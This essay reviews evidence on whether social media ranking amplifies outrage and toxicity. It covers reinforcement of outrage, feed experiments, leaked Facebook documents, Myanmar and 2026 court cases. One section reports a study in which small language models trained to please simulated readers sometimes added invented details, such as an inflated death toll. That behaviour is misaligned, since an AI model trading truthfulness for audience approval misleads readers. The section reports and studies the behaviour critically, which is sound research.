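In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether people who get likes and shares for expressing outrage go on to express more of it. They define moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. Outrage in this sense isn't always harmful, because it can drive campaigns against real injustice.

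Their explanation comes from reinforcement learning, the theory that people repeat behaviour that brought more reward than they expected. In its simplest form,

V′ = V + α(R − V)

where V is the number of likes a person expects for an outraged post, R is the number it gets, and α, between 0 and 1, is how fast the person learns. If someone expects 5 likes and gets 10, and α is 0.2, the expectation rises to 6 and outrage looks a little more worthwhile. Once the person has come to expect 10 likes, getting another 10 teaches nothing new.

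The researchers collected the tweet histories of 7,331 people, totaling 12.7 million tweets. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018, and the rest about a passenger forced off a United Airlines plane in 2017. The researchers identified outraged tweets with a classifier. They used a regression to relate each day's outrage to the feedback on the previous day's outraged tweets, controlling for how much the person tweeted, their number of followers, their recent outrage, and the feedback on their other tweets.

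When feedback doubled, say from 5 likes and shares to 10, people expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. That effect is small, but a tweet's feedback can grow much more than twofold. If every doubling had the same effect, ten doublings, from 5 likes and shares to about 5,000, would bring 22 to 34 per cent more outrage.

Some details fit the theory. People expressed more outrage after feedback that exceeded their average for the past week, and those with longer histories on Twitter responded less. But feedback below that average had no consistent effect. People in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, but likes influenced them less, perhaps because they had already learned from their feeds what was normal.

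Tweet histories can't establish cause. The result held up after a correction for events on particular days, but something else could still have raised both the likes and the outrage. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network and then chose 30 times whether to "post" an outraged tweet or a neutral one. They had an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. When the researchers gave outraged tweets more likes, participants chose them more and more often.

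In the second experiment, participants in a network where neutral tweets were normal got more likes for sharing them, and learned to choose them. Their odds of choosing a neutral tweet rose by about 6 per cent a round. In the network where outrage was normal and earned more likes, the odds of choosing an outraged tweet rose by about 3 per cent a round. Participants there had less to learn, since most chose outrage from the first round. Likes can therefore teach people restraint or outrage, depending on which is rewarded.

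Ranking is only one of the things that determine who gets those likes:

likes = viewers × likes per viewer

The number of likes a tweet gets depends on how many people see it, which ranking affects, and on how many of those people like it, which their tastes affect. If an outraged tweet gets 10 likes and a calm one gets 5, Twitter may have shown the outraged tweet to twice as many people, or the same number of people may have seen each tweet and liked the outraged one twice as often. In either case, the author sees 10 likes and learns that outrage gets more likes. Ranking would have caused the extra views in the first case, but in the second, outrage would get more likes even in a chronological feed.

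Brady and colleagues never varied the ranking. They infer its role from the fact that outrage draws engagement and that feeds rank by engagement. Brady argues in The Conversation that people are strongly inclined to learn from information that is prestigious, moral or emotional, or that comes from their own group, and that engagement-based ranking amplifies the same kinds of information. Brady also describes this research as being in its infancy. The study provides good laboratory evidence and suggestive Twitter evidence that rewards change what people post, but it did not test whether ranking supplied the rewards or what it did with the angrier posts. An experiment could begin to address these questions by showing the outraged posts of randomly chosen authors to more people and recording what those authors write next.

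### From reading toxic posts to writing them

People may also pick up hostility from what they read, without being rewarded for it. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through adverts on Twitter, and recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with a browser extension. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 of them for the next six weeks. It hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3, a software estimate that more than three in ten people would call the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

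The extension hid about 7 per cent of the text on the three platforms, usually within half a second, and cut the average toxicity of what these people saw by 73 per cent.

| Effect of hiding toxic text | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −9.2% | Not significant | −6.8% |
| Adverts shown | −27% | −5.7%* | Not measured |
| Toxicity of the user's own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | Not significant |

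*Significant only at the 10 per cent level.

People spent only 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.6 fewer on YouTube. They spent 1.8 minutes more on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. Still, a company that loses a quarter of its adverts when it removes toxic posts has a reason to leave them in place. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues again conclude that platforms face a trade-off between toxicity and engagement.

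Users who engaged less were not necessarily worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. There were signs that people wanted more money to read more posts like a hateful one than to read more like a similar neutral one, but there was no such difference for a post that only contained swearing. So toxic posts can attract clicks from people who would rather not have seen them.

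The evidence that toxicity spreads from reader to reader is that people's own writing became less toxic when their feeds were cleaner. They may have been imitating what they read, but a simpler possibility is that they saw fewer rude posts to respond to, since people often write rude comments in answer to rude posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured posts, comments and replies together, so their average can't separate imitation from provocation. In a final survey, people with cleaner feeds did not rate toxic statements differently from the control group. This doesn't support the idea that their standards had changed, though only about half the participants answered.

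An experiment in India suggests a limit to this spread. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed of a TikTok-like platform with random posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 per cent, but users shared a larger proportion of those they saw. A 37 per cent rise in that proportion would offset the fall in exposure.

Hiding toxic posts changed what people wrote but not what the platforms offered them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the content offered was 0.064 for people with the hiding switched on and 0.063 for the control group. If the training loop worked quickly, people who could no longer react to toxic posts might have been offered fewer of them. However, participants spent about 40 per cent of their Twitter and Facebook time on phones, where they could still react to toxic posts, and the figures include comments as well as ranked posts. The study also did not follow participants'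 milder posts to other readers. It therefore shows that what people read affected what they wrote on Facebook and Twitter in 2022, but it does not show a closed loop.

### A campaign that retrained a feed

On one short-video platform, the ranking seems to have learned from an experiment. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign against late-night use, in which celebrities recorded short videos urging people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and its total use by 2.18 per cent. The increase in engagement lasted for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

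Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Suppose it shows someone two such clips a week and the person watches one to the end. That could be chance, so the system keeps showing two. If a campaign forces it to show 40 and the person finishes 20, that is stronger evidence of interest, so the system can justifiably show more from then on. The researchers call the state before the campaign an "inaction zone" and the campaign itself "forced exploration". After the campaign ended, the system did give more weight to related videos.

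Of these studies, this one comes closest to a closed training loop on a live platform. Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the later rise in use. Why the rise lasted is less certain. Luo and colleagues argue that the changes across types of video and user point to the recommender rather than to novelty or persuasion. But users may also have grown fonder of celebrities during the campaign, and the data would look similar whether the recommender was responding to a new taste or detecting an existing one.

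The company had wanted people to sleep, but the system learned from the videos' appeal, not their message. A defender of the platform could still call this reflection, since the system identified what people enjoyed and supplied it. The videos were harmless. A burst of violent clips after an attack could in principle retrain a feed in the same way, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

### Posts written to win an audience

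A language model can learn from thousands of comparisons before it publishes anything, while human authors learn from one post at a time. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles. For each of 1,024 articles, a model wrote two posts, and 20 readers simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One method trained the model on the posts that most readers preferred, and the other also trained it to predict the readers' comments. The researchers then tested the models on new articles and used GPT-4o to detect disinformation, such as a post that raised a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80.

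The most striking result came from Qwen trained with comments. Its posts beat the untrained version's in 57.5 per cent of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. El and Zou repeated the tests with simulated readers described only by traits such as age, sex and income instead of by biographies.

| Simulated readers | Model | Trained on | Gain in win rate (points) | Change in disinformation |
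|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Choices | 5.4 | +139% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Choices and comments | 7.5 | +189% |
| Biographies | Llama | Choices | 2.8 | −15% |
| Biographies | Llama | Choices and comments | 2.4 | −29% |
| Demographic traits | Qwen | Choices | 2.4 | −12% |
| Demographic traits | Qwen | Choices and comments | 5.7 | +77% |
| Demographic traits | Llama | Choices | 5.1 | −25% |
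| Demographic traits | Llama | Choices and comments | 5.8 | −3% |

Engagement rose in all eight cases, but disinformation rose in only three. The 188.6 per cent figure in the paper's abstract is the largest of the eight. The experiment shows that training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful, but not that it usually does.

The loop closed within a simulation, where the readers' choices changed the model and the changed model wrote different posts. Every reader saw both posts, so there was no ranking algorithm. El and Zou also tested their method on people, who preferred the trained model's text in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, but those texts were sales pitches. The researchers acknowledge that real readers of news may know enough to reject an invented detail. On a real platform, a post must also rank high enough for readers to see it.

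### Multiplying results from separate studies

None of these studies follows harmful content all the way round a loop on a live platform. It is tempting to construct such a loop from separate results. The French audit of Twitter in early 2023 found that ranking raised the toxic share of tweets from followed accounts by 49 per cent. In the hiding experiment, a 73 per cent cut in toxic reading reduced the toxicity of people's tweets by 25 per cent, or about 0.34 per cent for each 1 per cent. Together, these figures suggest that ranking makes people's tweets 17 per cent more toxic. Other users then read those tweets and become more toxic in turn, and after many rounds the total approaches

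17 / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 26 per cent

Neither team measured this figure directly. One studied French volunteers and the other American participants, and they measured toxicity differently. The experiment that re-ranked hostile posts on X suggested that the effect of hiding toxic posts may be a poor guide to the effect of adding them. If participants wrote more mildly because they had fewer posts to reply rudely to, the effect may not spread from one reader to the next at all. People who write more toxic posts may also have few readers, or Twitter may rank their posts lower. Several of these problems could make the true figure much smaller than 26 per cent, but strong rewards for outrage could make it larger.

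The experiment on X in which the ranked feed changed whom users followed tracked successive steps of the loop in the same people but did not measure harm. To measure the whole loop for toxic posts, a platform would have to change the ranking for a connected group of users, record how many people each post reached and what its author wrote next, and then measure how widely the ranking spread the new posts.

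## Company documents, insiders and court cases

A platform can change the ranking for whole groups of connected users and record what they see and write for months, which outsiders cannot do. It can also detect much smaller effects. An experiment with n people in each of two groups can usually detect a difference of about

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. With 10,000 people in each group, that is 0.04, and with ten million it is about 0.001. The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which academics could barely tell from zero but a large platform could measure precisely.

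Platforms constantly run experiments on their feeds but publish few of the results. Most of what the public knows about these results comes from leaked documents, former employees and lawsuits.

### Facebook's 2018 formula

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

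Facebook measured the new feed's success with a points system:

| Reaction to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

It then multiplied the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. If replies count as significant comments and reposts as reshares without text, the calm post in the earlier example would score 0.30 and the provoking one 0.99. The provoking post would therefore score 3.3 times as high, almost the same ratio as under Twitter's 2023 weights.

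According to the Texas television station KVIA, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used the answers to adjust how it weighted relationships. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. But someone who calls comments meaningful may be thinking of a friend's congratulations, and the points system also gave credit for a stranger's insulting comment.

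Engagement improved in tests in August 2018. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose. Posts by close connections were more trustworthy than others, and users found them more meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

The data scientists blamed the formula's heavy weight on reshares for amplifying angry voices. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", so promoting reshares would promote that content too.

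Facebook at first counted each emoji reaction, including the angry one, five times as much as a like (Nieman Lab, 2021). *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that in 2018 other staff found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain low-quality news, political toxicity or health misinformation. Reducing the angry emoji's weight limited the spread of such posts, and Facebook later cut the weight to zero. Users had also said in surveys that they disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

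The emoji result is better evidence about ranking than the memo on reshares, because Facebook changed a weight and the content of the feed changed with it. At least part of the earlier exposure therefore came from the company's choice of weights, but how much is unknown without the test's full results.

### Complaints from publishers and parties

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral and that this gave publishers a reason to make more of them. He pointed to a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and every share came without text, the post earned as many points, before the multipliers, as 545,000 likes.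 BuzzFeed's videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble spreading.

Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. The new formula didn't help every divisive publisher. Breitbart, a hard-right news site, lost 46 per cent of its traffic over the same period, while ABC News lost 12 per cent.

Political parties told Facebook that its algorithm had influenced what they posted. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent, and that the team blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. The researchers quoted them as saying that they tried not to make such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar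 complaints, and some European parties said they had shifted their policies to do better on the platform.

These accounts are better evidence of the poster loop than most outsiders have, because the people who wrote the posts explained why they changed them. But the accounts are also convenient excuses for parties that wanted to attack their rivals anyway, and Poland had two elections due in 2019. The evidence from Spain is especially hard to interpret. Insults and threats on public Spanish Facebook pages about politics rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but those months followed clashes over Catalan independence.

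If the Polish team was right about the cause, comparing ranked and chronological feeds would not have shown its effect. The party was writing 60 per cent more negative posts, so its followers would have seen 60 per cent more of them even in a chronological feed.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Later the team responsible for the quality of content examined a part of the ranking formula called "downstream MSI", which boosted a post if Facebook predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, cutting this boost for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020.

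Anna Stepanov, who led work on these problems, then proposed a wider change to Zuckerberg. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that he was open to testing it but had said that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a significant loss of the interactions the points system counted. The memo weakens Clegg's later argument from the company's long-term interests, since Zuckerberg made the fix conditional on how much engagement it would lose. He did not reject every fix, however, as Facebook had already changed the ranking in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, and it took further emergency measures around the 2020 American election.

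When the documents became public in September 2021, the Facebook spokesman Andy Stone asked, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In another statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company said the 2018 change aimed to improve people's experience by favouring posts that inspire interactions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said any algorithm risks promoting some objectionable content and that Facebook had a team to deal with it.

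Stone's point about history is a good answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole, but not to the staff's narrower claim that the 2018 formula gave anger and falsehood more reach than before. Backstrom partly conceded that claim for politics when he said Facebook had decided that, for sensitive topics, the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. In August 2021 the company expanded tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

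The documents are not a fair sample of what Facebook knew. Haugen chose what to copy, journalists chose what to quote, and many of the employees who wrote the documents were on teams assigned to find problems. Gizmodo, which published a large set of the ranking documents, calls them "unfiltered, if fragmented". A warning in a memo may be based on a large experiment or a colleague's hunch, and readers often can't tell which. Facebook could correct any false impression by publishing the experiments in full.

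### How people joined extremist groups

The most quoted internal figure concerns recommendations of groups rather than posts. In May 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal Facebook presentation from 2016. According to the presentation, 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools, mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". It concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem".

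The figure shows how people joined, but not whether they would have joined without a recommendation. If none of the 64 in every 100 people who joined through a recommendation would otherwise have found the group, recommendations raised membership from 36 to 100, an amplification of 178 per cent over a baseline of no recommendations. If half of the 64 would have found the group by searching or through friends, the amplification was 47 per cent.

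The figure also does not show that the system favoured extremism. If 64 per cent of people who joined gardening groups also came through recommendations, Facebook was recommending extremist groups in the same way as any others. Recommending extremist groups would still be a serious fault, and the company could switch the feature off. In January 2021 Zuckerberg said Facebook would permanently stop recommending political groups.

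The figure does cover how people came to join groups, which Facebook could see for each person. Chen and colleagues' YouTube browsing records, by contrast, did not show how most subscribers had first found extremist channels.

### Competition with TikTok

In March 2026 the BBC broadcast *Inside the Rage Machine*, a documentary in which more than a dozen insiders and whistleblowers discussed Meta and TikTok. One was a former Meta engineer whom the programme called Tim, according to Arise News' *Meta, TikTok put engagement ahead of safety*. He said senior managers had told staff to compete with TikTok by allowing more "borderline" content in feeds, meaning harmful posts such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said in the BBC's report by Marianna Spring and Mike Radford, which MyJoyOnline republished.

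The insiders also said Meta assigned 700 people to Instagram Reels while refusing safety teams the specialists they asked for, according to Ground News' *TikTok and Meta risked safety to win algorithm arms race, whistleblowers say*. Meta replied that any suggestion that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain "is wrong".

If Tim's account is accurate, exposure to borderline posts rose because the company relaxed a restriction, not because users developed a taste for them. His account also suggests why a company might act against the long-term interest that Clegg described. A manager who is losing users to a rival this quarter may not wait ten years for a calmer feed to pay off. But this is one person's recollection of an instruction and its motive, and it includes no measurement of how much more borderline content people then saw.

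The evidence from TikTok concerned how staff handled complaints. An employee showed the BBC internal dashboards and other evidence that staff had to prioritise several cases involving politicians over reports of harmful posts featuring children. The employee said the aim was to keep good relations with political figures and so avoid regulation or bans. TikTok rejected the whistleblowers' claims. Even if the claims are true, slow handling of complaints leaves harmful posts online but does not show that the algorithm favours them.

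### Myanmar

The same difficulty arises in the most serious case, Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Facebook was effectively the internet for most users in Myanmar, and by then hatred of the Rohingya had circulated on it for years.

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission did not measure the effect of ranking. It called for an independent examination of how far posts and messages had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in the country.

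Facebook commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR found that people had used the platform to incite violence offline, but wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. Its recommendations were mostly about enforcing content rules and working with local groups. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent the abuse.

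Amnesty International went furthest in blaming the algorithm. Its 2022 report, *The Social Atrocity*, concluded that Meta's algorithms had proactively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had substantially contributed to abuses against them. The report relied partly on Haugen's documents. In one from 2019, an employee wrote that virality, recommendations and "optimizing for engagement" were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on Facebook. Another concerned a video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for inciting hatred of Muslims. Over 70 per cent of its views came after Facebook recommended it to people who had watched something else.

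Those documents and the "meaningful social interactions" formula both date from after the violence of 2017. The documents make it plausible that an earlier engagement-based ranking had the same effect, but they don't measure its effect. The share of views that came from recommendations has the same weakness as the figure for extremist groups, because some of those viewers might have found the video anyway.

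There is strong evidence for two other causes. Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese, with only two in early 2015, according to a Reuters investigation. The army also ran its own propaganda operation on the platform. In August 2018, Facebook removed military-linked pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers. A chronological feed would also have shown the propaganda to those followers, although earlier recommendations may have helped the pages gain followers in the first place.

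Views of hateful posts depend on all of these:

V = P × (1 − m) × r

where P is the number of hateful posts, m is the share that moderators remove before anyone sees them, and r is the average number of views for each of the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 hateful posts, moderators remove 4 per cent, and ranking doubles the views of each from 1,000 to 2,000. People then see hateful posts 1.92 million times. Removing half the posts would reduce this to 1 million, and ending the ranking's effect would reduce it to 0.96 million. The total is almost the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the moderation or the ranking was more at fault.

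Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* uses disclosures by two whistleblowers and a newspaper investigation to examine Meta's moderation and what the company knew about its algorithm. These are the right questions, but only Facebook has the logs from 2016 and 2017 that could separate the effects of moderation from those of the algorithm. The UN mission, BSR and Amnesty all found that Facebook had played a serious part, but none of them determined how much of that was due to ranking.

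### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley G.M. The jury decided that the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). She had developed anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts, according to the American broadcaster KQ2. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the seven-week trial.

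The jury had to decide whether the companies were negligent, whether they failed to warn of risks, and whether this was a substantial factor in her harm. Under California law, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be its only cause. The jury only has to find this more likely than not. Jurors could therefore accept that a plaintiff had other serious troubles and still find the companies liable.

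Her case concerned features that make an app hard to put down, such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and notifications. Her lawyers also used the companies' own research. In his opening statement, Mark Lanier told the jury about Project Myst, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. He said it found that children who had suffered trauma or stress were especially vulnerable to addiction, and that parental supervision made little difference. Such a survey can show that Meta knew which children were at risk, but not that the app caused their troubles, and it didn't cover what the feed recommended.

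Meta argued that Kaley had faced serious difficulties before she used social media. After the verdict, Google spokesman José Castañeda said the case misunderstood YouTube, which he called a responsibly built streaming platform and "not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned Meta 70 per cent of the responsibility and YouTube 30 per cent. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The percentages divide blame between the two defendants and do not measure how much of her illness Instagram caused. The jury heard the history of one person, so the percentages are not evidence about the average teenager.

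### The legal line between content and design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US federal law, gives platforms broad protection from lawsuits over what their users post. Under it, a platform can't be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. Plaintiffs' lawyers have therefore built their cases on the platforms' design and on what companies told the public. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, calls this a deliberate strategy.

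Meta and Google asked for a new trial, arguing that Section 230 protected them, but Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June 2026. She held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that she also rejected a free-speech defence based on the First Amendment.

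The distinction is clear for a notification or an endless scroll, which work in the same way whether the next video is about cake or suicide. Such features can still increase exposure to harmful content:

harmful posts seen = posts seen × harmful share

Suppose a girl sees 200 posts a day, 3 per cent of them harmful. If endless scrolling raises her total to 300 and the harmful share stays the same, she sees nine harmful posts a day instead of six. Her exposure has risen by half, but there is no amplification in the sense of a larger harmful share. The Los Angeles case was mainly about increased exposure, and because jurors had to set content aside, their verdict is weak evidence about whether recommender systems raise the harmful share.

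Ranking is harder to classify because it is a design choice about content, and courts have disagreed about it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook when its algorithms recommended posts by Hamas. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court, in Philadelphia, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had shown her.

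The disagreement resembles the one between Clegg and his critics. Both are about whether a recommendation only passes on what others have posted or expresses the company's own judgement, for which the company would be responsible. But a court can decide who is responsible without finding out whether the algorithm showed more harmful videos than a chronological feed would have. A company may be liable for recommending one video even if its system reduces exposure to such videos on average.

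### Later verdicts and settlements

Few of the cases have reached a verdict:

| Case | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kaley G.M. against Meta and YouTube | $6 million verdict; both companies appealed in July |
| New Mexico against Meta | $375 million verdict in March; court ordered a further $567 million in August |
| Breathitt school district, Kentucky, against four companies | $27 million settlement in May |
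| R.K.C., a Florida minor, against four companies | Settled with Google, TikTok and Snap; dropped the claim against Meta without payment |
| 47 states against Meta | Settlement of about $17 billion in August |
| K.D.B. and S.J., two young women | K.D.B. settled with Meta in October, and both settled with Snap in November |

New Mexico's case relied instead on state investigators who posed as children, recorded the sexual solicitations they received and documented how Meta responded, according to Associated Press' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The method resembles the audits that used accounts set up to look like teenagers', but the jury had to decide whether Meta had broken a consumer-protection law. A company can break such a law by misleading parents about safety, regardless of how it ranks content.

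The federal trial might have produced more evidence about the feed. Four states, the first of 29 to bring their claims to trial, planned to use Meta's own records to argue that it had known its apps were addictive and had misled the public. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta had consistently put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. The states also disputed that Meta had given teenagers adequate control. According to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), they accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of promoting a feature called "Take a Break" although few teenagers used it. If so, the feature's availability is poor evidence that users chose what they saw.

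Meta settled about a week into the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) lists the main terms. Meta will limit young users' daily time, stop notifications during school hours, restrict features such as like counts, and strengthen controls on bullying and on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. An independent auditor will assess how well these measures work. Before the trial, the states were expected to ask the court to make Meta delete algorithms built on children's data, but the reported terms do not require this.

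The payments run over ten years and average about 0.8 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. Part of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying the same amount between them. That condition reflects the competitive pressure Tim described, since Meta has less to lose from a daily time limit if teenagers can't avoid it by moving to TikTok.

Neither a settlement nor a withdrawal like R.K.C.'s establishes whether the claims were true. Settlements also end the questioning of witnesses under oath, which is one of the few ways the public can learn about a platform's experiments. The next federal trials, in cases brought by school districts in Tucson, Arizona, and Charleston County, South Carolina, are due in February 2027.
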